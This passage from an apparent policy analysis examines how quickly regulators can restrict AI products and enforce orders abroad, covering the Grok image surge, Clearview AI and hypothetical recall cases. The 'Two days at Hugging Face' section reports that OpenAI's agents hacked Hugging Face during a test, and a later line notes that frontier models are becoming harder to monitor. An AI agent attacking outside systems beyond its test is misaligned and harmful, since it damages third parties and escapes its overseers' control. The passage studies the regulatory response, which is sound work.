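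- before it issues a binding order;
- before the order affects users.

Suppose Brindle-2 starts guiding attacks on hospitals on 1 March. The AI Office hears about it on 5 March, sends formal questions on 20 March and requests a recall in September. Brindle then switches the model off within an hour. Almost all the delay came between the formal questions and the recall request, so a faster off-switch would have saved at most an hour.

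### Eight cases compared

The table counts days from the event in the second column, which is day 0.

| Authority and product | Day 0 | First formal step | Binding order or recall | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Release on 9 June 2026 | Day 3 | Day 3 | Day 3, within hours |
| California, Waymo | Cars enter a closed freeway section on 5 November 2026 | Day 6 | Day 6 | Day 6 |
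| Italy, ChatGPT | Data breach on 20 March 2023 | Day 10 | Day 10 | Soon after the order |
| Malaysia, Grok | Surge in sexual images starts on 31 December 2025 | Day 3 | Day 11 | Day 11 |
| European Commission, Grok | The same surge | Day 8 | None by day 337 | None from an order |
| NHTSA, Tesla Autopilot | Investigation opens in August 2021 | Day 0 | About day 850, when Tesla filed the recall | About day 960, when 90% of cars had the update |
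| FTC, Everalbum | First training on users' photos in September 2017 | Not public | About day 1,330 | Deletion due within 90 days of the order |
| European Commission, Hugging Face break-in | Attack starts on 9 July 2026 | Day 51 | None by day 150 | None from an order |

The choice of day 0 affects the results a good deal. Officials alleged no harm from Fable 5 before the Commerce letter, so its row starts with the release. Tesla's row starts after the crashes that prompted the investigation, which makes NHTSA look faster than it was. California also looks faster than it was, because Waymo's cars were already driving into closed construction zones before the company's June recall. The freeway ban came about five months after that recall.

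In the three fastest cases, the authority issued the order as its first formal step, without sending questions and waiting for answers.

### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the company that owns the social network X. It has a public account on X, where users can ask it to alter pictures. In late December 2025 it gained a feature for editing images other people had posted. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls both businesses, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests soared. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and the account posted the results publicly.

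In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexual.

The New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to pick out pictures of women and the other to judge whether they were sexual. Staff then checked a selection by hand. The newspaper concluded that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised pictures of women.

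The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images from 29 December to 8 January, or 190 a minute, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised and applied that share to the 4.6 million images it thought Grok had made in that period. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 in total.

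The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The Times counted only women, while the Center also counted men and children, and treated underwear and swimwear as sexual. Neither figure is a count of unlawful images, since some of the people shown may have asked for the picture. The figure for children rests on only 101 images, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Even by the low estimates, the harm is too widespread for any regulator to handle image by image.

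Three governments blocked the service:

- **Indonesia** blocked Grok on 10 January, after initial findings that it lacked effective safeguards, as Ng and Tarigan (2026), in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, reported. The government restored access on 1 February, conditionally and under supervision.
- **Malaysia** blocked it on 11 January by instructing internet providers to cut off the website and app. It lifted the block on 23 January, after X confirmed that it had added the required safeguards.
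- **The Philippines** ordered internet providers to block it on 16 January under its cybercrime law. It lifted the block on 21 January, after officials had checked the new safeguards, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026).

On 8 January, before the first block began, X limited image creation to users who paid for certain features, which sharply reduced the number of images. On 14 January it stopped its Grok account from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and her colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual images in private.

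The European Commission quickly condemned the images, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters on 5 January that some of them were illegal and had "no place in Europe". If X had switched the feature off that evening, about 1.5 million of the 4.4 million images would not have been made, assuming Grok produced them at a steady rate. On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. The order preserved evidence but did not affect what Grok could do.

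On 26 January the European Commission opened a formal case under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) still described the outcome as open on 3 December.

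Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, was no faster. It opened an investigation in January and by October had only reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*.

Complaints would have been a poor guide to how urgent the problem was. Malaysia's regulator recorded only 17 reports or complaints about Grok, according to Newswav's *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups*, although the images were public and numbered in the millions. Regulators could have learned much more by sampling Grok's posts, as the Center did.

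### Two days at Hugging Face

The Grok surge lasted long enough for governments to notice it, but the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was probably over before any government knew about it.

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start to 9 July, during an OpenAI test, while OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face itself to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, or about six a minute if all of them fell within those two days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

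An authority that could order a shutdown within an hour would therefore have had nobody to send the order to until a week after the attack. An order at that point could still have prevented a second attack. Faster reporting would have helped only a little, because even New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is longer than the attack lasted.

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission had no powers to enforce the AI Act against model providers until 2 August, so it could not have issued an order in July. It sent providers its first requests for information on 29 August, but these were general. Virkkunen met the scientific panel on 9 October, and on its advice the AI Office sent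 more requests, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

The companies' last replies arrived on 24 November, 138 days after the attack began. By then OpenAI had changed its safeguards and paused some of its work without any order from the Commission. The case's remaining purpose is to establish whether the companies broke the rules and to deter future failures, which is worthwhile but different from stopping harm.

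### Why some authorities act within hours

The fast cases share several features, and no authority needs all of them.

In some cases, one person can decide. Lutnick signed the Commerce letter without an interagency review, and the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, imposed the ChatGPT limit alone. But the European Commission must consult the AI Board before testing a model.

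**Companies make their case after the restriction takes effect.** Anthropic and OpenAI both did so after their models had gone offline. The Garante questioned DeepSeek before acting, but banned the service two days later because it found the company's quick reply inadequate.

Authorities can act faster when they have to prove little. California could put the burden of proof on Waymo because the company needs a permit, and Indonesia acted on initial findings. The FTC and NHTSA, by contrast, have to build a case that would hold up if the company fought it.

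Withdrawal can be fast when somebody can switch the product off centrally, as when Anthropic disabled two models worldwide in an evening. Tesla could also send its update over the internet, but the update still took more than three months to reach 90% of the cars.

Internet providers carried out Malaysia's block, so the country did not need xAI's help. An authority can use this method against a foreign company that ignores it, but a block stops only the service it names. If Malaysia blocked Brindle Chat, pupils there could still use Brindle-2 through Oakwell's homework helper.

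### What the slower authorities gain

The main benefit of delay is a better chance of being right. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with less capable models in June, after the shutdown. If Commerce had asked for that comparison first, it might have accepted a new filter instead of cutting off millions of users. The order lasted only 18 days, but those users received no hearing of their own.

Whether or not the authority is right, fairness also requires that a company know what it is accused of and have a chance to answer before it loses its product.

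Hearing a company need not take months, though. Malaysia sent X notices on 3 and 8 January and received replies on 7 and 9 January. Newswav's *MCMC Temporarily Blocks AI Platform Grok* reports that the replies mostly described how users could report bad images and did little to address the tool's design. The regulator judged them insufficient and blocked Grok two days after the second reply, eight days after its first notice. That case was easy to judge because anyone could see what Grok was producing. Judging whether Brindle-2 gives hackers more help than a search engine does is much harder and might take more than eight days.

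A long inquiry does not guarantee a good remedy. NHTSA investigated Autopilot for more than two years and then doubted whether the recall had worked. The European Commission is building secure environments in which to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This may allow it to shorten its inquiries.

How certain an authority should be before it switches a model off depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose Brindle-2 causes €10 million of damage a day if it is dangerous, and switching it off costs its customers €2 million a day. The expected cost of waiting for more evidence is then €10 million a day multiplied by the chance that the model is dangerous. If that chance is more than one in five, it is cheaper to switch the model off while the authority investigates.

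That is a low threshold, and an authority that applied it would often switch off safe models. If there were a 25% chance that a model was dangerous, switching it off would be right, but three times out of four it would turn out to be safe. Such an order is defensible only if it is short and the authority keeps investigating while it lasts. After a week, investigators should know more, and Brindle may have repaired the fault. An order based on early evidence should therefore lapse unless the authority can justify it again.

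The same reasoning counts against using urgent orders for destruction, because Brindle can switch a model back on but cannot restore one it has deleted. Unlawful training data also rarely causes new harm by the hour, unless the model is giving out people's private information, and a temporary shutdown can stop that. The FTC's delay over Everalbum was therefore less serious than the same delay would have been over Grok, though Everalbum profited from its technology in the meantime.

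### Which urgent powers reach a model

Several laws let an authority act first and examine the case fully later. Most of them apply to something other than a general-purpose model.

EU market surveillance law normally gives a company at least 10 working days to respond before an authority takes a measure against its product. Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020 lets the authority skip this step in urgent cases, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Spain's authority could use this exception against Tansy's chatbot, but only after finding a breach.

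Model providers have the same procedural rights, so the exception probably applies to them too. If so, the Commission could request a recall of Brindle-2 without hearing Brindle first. But if Brindle refused, the Commission would still have to go through the slower procedure for a fine, so skipping the hearing saves time mainly when the company is willing to comply.

The three-month provisional measures under Article 66 of the GDPR would have suited the Grok case well, because the photographs showed identifiable people who had not agreed to the changes. A national authority could have used them in the first week of January. It could also use them to stop Brindle-2 in its own country, but only to address a threat to people's data rights.

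Under the DSA, the Commission can order interim measures against a very large platform once it has opened a case. It must show urgency and a risk of serious damage to users, and make an initial finding of a breach. The Commission could use this power against X from 26 January, but the surge was over by then. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that the Commission might order interim measures if X made no meaningful changes. X had made some changes, which may be why no interim order has become public.

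The DSA can apply to Grok because Grok is part of X. Guido Noto La Diega, a law professor at the University of Strathclyde, says in EUobserver's *Grok's illegal online content* that the Commission can order such a feature "changed or switched off". It is less clear whether the Commission could act against Grok's separate app and website. Vergnolle found that Grok comes in three variants and argues that it is either part of X's service or a related system. The DSA would not apply to Brindle-2 or to Brindle Chat, which is neither a designated platform nor part of one.

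The Commission can also use the DSA to pressure companies that help such tools spread. When the AI Act's ban on nonconsensual sexual images took effect in December, the Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they were protecting users, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*.

The only urgent EU power written for AI models is in the implementing regulation that the Commission adopted in 2026, and the legal basis for that power is doubtful. The Commission can use it to order interim measures only before opening formal proceedings, whereas the Digital Services Act allows such measures only after a case is opened. If the Commission opens formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, as Bloomberg's sources expect, it will apparently lose the power to issue an urgent order in those cases. It could still send requests under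 Article 93 of the AI Act.

The US Commerce Department can stop a model within hours, but only on export grounds. The FDA can stop supply before a hearing, but only for medical devices. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar power for AI models, but it is still a bill.

So the European Commission could act quickly against Brindle-2 only by using a power that Brindle could plausibly challenge, or by making a request that Brindle could refuse if it accepted a fine. National privacy authorities have a firmer power, but they can use it only for some kinds of harm.

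An authority can save more time by acting before a product launches. X had to assess the risks of its services every year, yet none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok, according to Vergnolle. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission is also investigating whether X should have sent it a separate risk report before adding Grok's features to the platform. The Commission had already asked X about Grok in September 2025, after the chatbot produced antisemitic posts. A report on the image-editing feature that December would have given officials a reason to question the feature before anyone used it.

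## Can an order be enforced abroad and survive in court?

Even an order issued quickly fails if the company ignores it or a judge suspends it. Many leading developers are American or Chinese, so a European authority will often face a company whose headquarters and engineers are on another continent.

### Reaching a developer in another country

Article 54 of the AI Act requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market, which gives the Commission a contact there. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation available for ten years and cooperates with the AI Office, which can write to the representative instead of the provider. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the Office why. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.

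This makes it possible to deliver an order, but a representative in Dublin cannot switch off a model in California. Article 101 provides for fines on providers but does not mention representatives.

A fine works best against a company with assets in Europe that can be seized. The EU treaties let the Commission collect fines through national courts, for instance from Brindle's bank account in Ireland. The Commission can't expect the same help in the United States. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) cites a warning, in a study for the EDPB, that many countries, including the United States, do not treat foreign administrative penalties as binding.

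If the developer won't pay or obey, an authority can put pressure on the companies that connect the developer to its users. Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020 allows this for dangerous products, including AI systems. When nothing else would remove a serious risk, an authority can require content to be removed from a website or app, and if nobody complies, it can have internet providers restrict access. A Spanish authority could use this power against Tansy's chatbot, but Article 93 contains no similar power over a model such as Brindle-2.

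Enforcement through cloud hosts is less certain. Amazon's cloud division cut off Fable 5 in June because Anthropic asked it to. If Brindle refused a recall, a host would have to act against its own customer to cut off Brindle-2, and Article 93 would not require it to do so. The host might still cut off the model, since large cloud companies have European businesses to protect.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, is an example of a developer with almost nothing to lose in Europe. It collects pictures of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool that matches a photograph against them. According to noyb, an Austrian privacy group, the company says it has more than 60 billion photos. Authorities in several countries found its practices unlawful.

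| Authority | Penalty or order | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2021 | Stop the service there; make best efforts to stop collecting and delete residents' facial data | Two courts upheld the order, and Clearview has asked Canada's Supreme Court to hear the case |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | £7.55 million; delete residents' data | Still in the courts |
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million; delete Italians' data | Unpaid, and the data not deleted, when the regulator last commented |
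| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | Officials could not deliver the notice |
| France, 2022 | €20 million | A further penalty in 2023 for not paying |
| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued | Clearview did not object, so it lost the right to appeal |

The Greek newsroom Solomon, working with Italy's IrpiMedia, estimated Clearview's EU penalties at roughly €100 million and found that the company had paid none by April 2025. That October, The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reported noyb's statement that the fines were still unpaid. No payment has become public since.

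The Greek authority could not deliver its decision to Clearview. It sent the notice through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, and a consular document of September 2024 recorded that "no representative showed up to receive it". The GDPR required Clearview to appoint an EU representative, as the AI Act requires of model providers, but Clearview never did. This duty is therefore least useful against companies that refuse to cooperate.

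On deletion, Clearview argued that it could not comply. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said nobody can tell from a photo on the internet whether a person is French. But Clearview had told a court in Illinois that it could take steps to exclude that state's residents. The British Columbia regulator asked why it couldn't do the same there, and the province's Supreme Court found the question reasonable. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, the judge dismissed Clearview's "bald assertion" that it could not. If a developer claims it can't remove certain people's data from a model, regulators will probably check what it has told other courts.

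The orders to stop serving customers had more success. Canadian Lawyer reports that Clearview told Canadian regulators it had left the market, and in 2024 its chief legal officer said it had no customers in the EU. It is hard to tell how much of that was due to the orders, since Biometric Update notes that Clearview never fully launched in Europe. The difference still matters for AI models. If Brindle left the EU to escape a recall, its European customers would lose Brindle-2, as the recall intended. But a deletion order, or an order about a model that only the developer uses, depends on the developer doing something on its own computers.

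### Clearview in court

The British case has lasted more than four years without a decision on whether the penalty was justified. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* records that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued its fine and deletion order in May 2022 and that a tribunal quashed the fine in October 2023. The tribunal held that the ICO had no jurisdiction.

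In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal disagreed. It held that UK data protection law covers Clearview, although the company is foreign, because its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) adds that working for foreign police and governments did not take Clearview outside the law.

Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that the deletion order could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Privacy International, a charity that intervened in the case, replied that only governments can claim state immunity, so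 a private contractor cannot rely on its clients' immunity. No judgment had become public by 6 December 2026. If the ICO wins, the case returns to the first tribunal, which must decide whether the fine and the order were right.

British Columbia's Court of Appeal reached a firmer result on 18 February 2026. It upheld the order because Clearview's online activities had a "real and substantial connection" to the province, according to the law firm Carters' *B.C. Court of Appeal Upholds Privacy Order Against Clearview AI* (2026). The Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) shows that Clearview applied for permission to appeal in April. No decision on that application has become public.

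A ruling on jurisdiction confirms that a regulator may issue an order, but the regulator must still collect the fine. Regulators have therefore tried other methods. The Dutch authority warned Dutch organisations that they may not use Clearview, and it has looked into making the company's directors personally liable. Italy's regulator hoped that the American Federal Trade Commission would formally notify Clearview, after which a US judge might order the company to cooperate. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who may care more about a conviction than about a fine that cannot be collected.

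American lawsuits were the most expensive threat to Clearview. In 2024 it settled privacy claims in Illinois in a deal that lawyers thought could be worth more than $50 million, according to TRT World's *Dutch watchdog levies fine on Clearview over 'illegal database' of faces*. An appeals court has since thrown out the settlement, partly because of its "meager" benefits for people across the country, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

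### Companies that cannot simply leave

Large AI companies have far more at stake in Europe than Clearview did, so the Commission's dispute with Meta over WhatsApp is a better guide to how they might respond. In October 2025 Meta barred rival AI assistants from its WhatsApp service for businesses. The Commission opened a competition case in December and sent formal objections in February, and in March Meta let the rivals back in for a fee. The Commission thought the fee had the same effect as the ban, and on 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore access while the inquiry continued.

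Meta faces fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys the order, compared with 3% for a model provider under the AI Act. It called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal, according to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. Meta changed its policy under pressure and then prepared to challenge the order in court, while Clearview mostly ignored European authorities.

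In Canada, OpenAI is challenging an order that only requires it to produce documents. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the province's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI about the killer's use of ChatGPT. The company did not supply the information. The commissioner began an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce the documents in September. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported on 30 October that OpenAI had asked a court to review the order. By then, the commissioner had been seeking the information for eight months.

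### Annulling a Commission decision

If the Commission requested a recall of Brindle-2, Brindle would have two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the measure. It could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

The courts would probably treat an Article 93 request as an act they can annul, because the Commission can fine Brindle for refusing it. The Commission might first argue that the courts review only acts with binding legal effects and that a "request" has none, but that would be awkward to reconcile with fining a refusal.

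Brindle could then argue that the Commission lacked the power, skipped a required step, gave poor reasons or got the facts wrong. The first argument would be strongest against an urgent order under the Commission's 2026 implementing regulation, because the AI Act has no article expressly allowing interim measures for models. In the WhatsApp case, the Commission relied on Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, which expressly allows such measures in competition cases, as Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains.

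A recall would also have to be proportionate, which in EU law means passing three tests:

1. **Suitability.** The recall must help to achieve its aim. Brindle might show that other models on sale give hackers the same help, as Anthropic tried to show in June.
2. **Necessity.** No milder measure may work equally well. If a new filter would stop the attacks, the recall fails here.
3. **Balance.** The harm from the recall must not be out of proportion to its benefit. The court would count the losses of Oakwell's schools and of any hospital that relies on the model.

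Brindle would probably argue mainly that the order was unnecessary. The Commission could best prepare by trying mitigation first and recording why it failed, or by explaining why there was no time to try it. EU judges usually give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions, but they check that its evidence is accurate, complete and supports the conclusion. They have more freedom over fines, which the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase under Article 101 of the AI Act.

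### Suspending an order meanwhile

An annulment case can take years, and filing one doesn't pause the Commission's measure. Brindle would need a separate court order to suspend it. The judge would ask whether Brindle has a reasonable case at first sight, whether it would suffer serious and irreparable damage before the final judgment, and whether its interests outweigh the public interest in applying the measure at once.

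The Amazon case shows how hard the last condition can be to meet. In April 2023 the Commission designated Amazon's store a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act, so Amazon had to publish a searchable archive of its advertisements. Amazon objected that this would reveal confidential information to rivals, and in September 2023 the president of the General Court suspended that duty. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the suspension in March 2024. The judge accepted that Amazon had a serious argument and would probably suffer irreparable harm, but held that delaying the law's application, possibly for several years, would be worse.

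Most applicants fail earlier, because they do not show urgency. In May 2026 Poland asked the Court of Justice to suspend a decision by the Council, which represents the member states' governments, to provisionally apply a trade agreement with South American countries. Poland argued, among other things, that the decision was unlawful and that cheaper imports would cut farmers' incomes. On 29 September, 142 days after the request, the court's vice-president refused because Poland had not sufficiently shown that serious and irreparable damage was likely, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application* (2026). A judge can freeze a measure while considering such a request, but need not.

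Lost income rarely counts as irreparable harm unless it threatens the company's survival, because the company can claim damages later. Brindle earns €500 million of its €2 billion turnover in the EU, so it would struggle to show that a recall would destroy it. A small developer with only European customers would have a better case. An order to delete the weights would be easiest to suspend, since no later judgment could bring them back.

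### The American limits

American companies would challenge a shutdown order mainly on three grounds: that no statute allows it, that they had no proper hearing, and that the order restricts speech. No court has yet ruled on these grounds in a case about shutting down a frontier model, although related cases give some guidance.

An agency has only the powers that Congress has given it. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. That would make it harder for an agency to defend stretching an old law to cover AI. The argument that an agency exceeded its powers has had mixed results in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but those rulings concern what the government buys, so they are of little help in judging a ban on everyone else's use. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the June export order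 raises the question more directly but remains undecided.

The Constitution's guarantee of due process generally entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government takes its property. In an emergency, courts let officials act first if a prompt hearing follows. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders follow that pattern, but the AI Kill Switch Act's weaker review looks easier to challenge in court.

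Export orders are harder to challenge on procedure. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to sue federal agencies. A company would have to show that officials acted entirely outside their authority under the statute or violated the Constitution.

The argument about speech is the least settled. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing encryption software. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that his source code was protected speech, but the court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected. A developer that wanted to publish weights could rely on that reasoning, but people don't write or read weights to exchange ideas, as they do with source code.

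A model's answers look more like speech. In a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a boy who had died by suicide, a federal judge in Florida said in May 2025 that she was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The judge did let the company raise its users' right to receive information. The ruling does not bind other courts.

Even if the model's answers are protected speech, a shutdown could survive in court. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States. The court assumed that the law affected speech, but found it justified by the government's concern about a foreign adversary collecting Americans' data. An official who shut down Brindle-2 because it helped hackers would have a similar defence, but would probably lose if the reason was the model's political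 answers.

### Who would do the work

A recall needs careful evidence to survive in court, and few people at the AI Office could gather it. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the office's evaluation unit at 36 people. Two days later, a Commission official gave Tech Policy Press slightly different numbers: 145 staff in six teams, with 38 people working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed another 38 enforcement posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

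Those teams would have to test models, answer providers' objections and defend the results in court against companies that can hire far more people. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Tech Policy Press that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Office's first requests for information, some about missing training summaries, suggest that it is spreading its effort more widely.

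Outside experts make up some of the difference, including the scientific panel, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh with Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, and any independent testers the Commission hires. But the Commission still needs its own staff to judge the results.

In its November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

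### Pressure from Washington and from campaigners

Most of the companies the Commission would have to act against are American, and President Trump treats European fines on them as a trade dispute. When the Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 for breaching the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". EU officials respond that the rules apply equally to every company, according to Anadolu Agency's *Major fines, lawsuits against Big Tech over AI and data practices*.

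The threats did not prevent the Google fine, or a €120 million fine on X in December 2025. It is hard to judge whether they have made the Commission more cautious about AI. The Commission has made no Article 93 request so far, but that may only be because it is waiting for answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. A recall would be a bigger provocation than a fine, because European customers would lose an American product overnight.

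Before the powers took effect, however, researchers and civil society groups wrote a letter urging the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation was behind the letter, thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years. The six months end in early February 2027.

In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders in another open letter to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They also asked the EU to build the means to check providers' claims about their models, since the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations.

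The November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, may have changed the politics. EU officials hope a weaker Trump will make an international agreement on AI more likely, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. But as president, Trump still largely decides tariffs on European goods.
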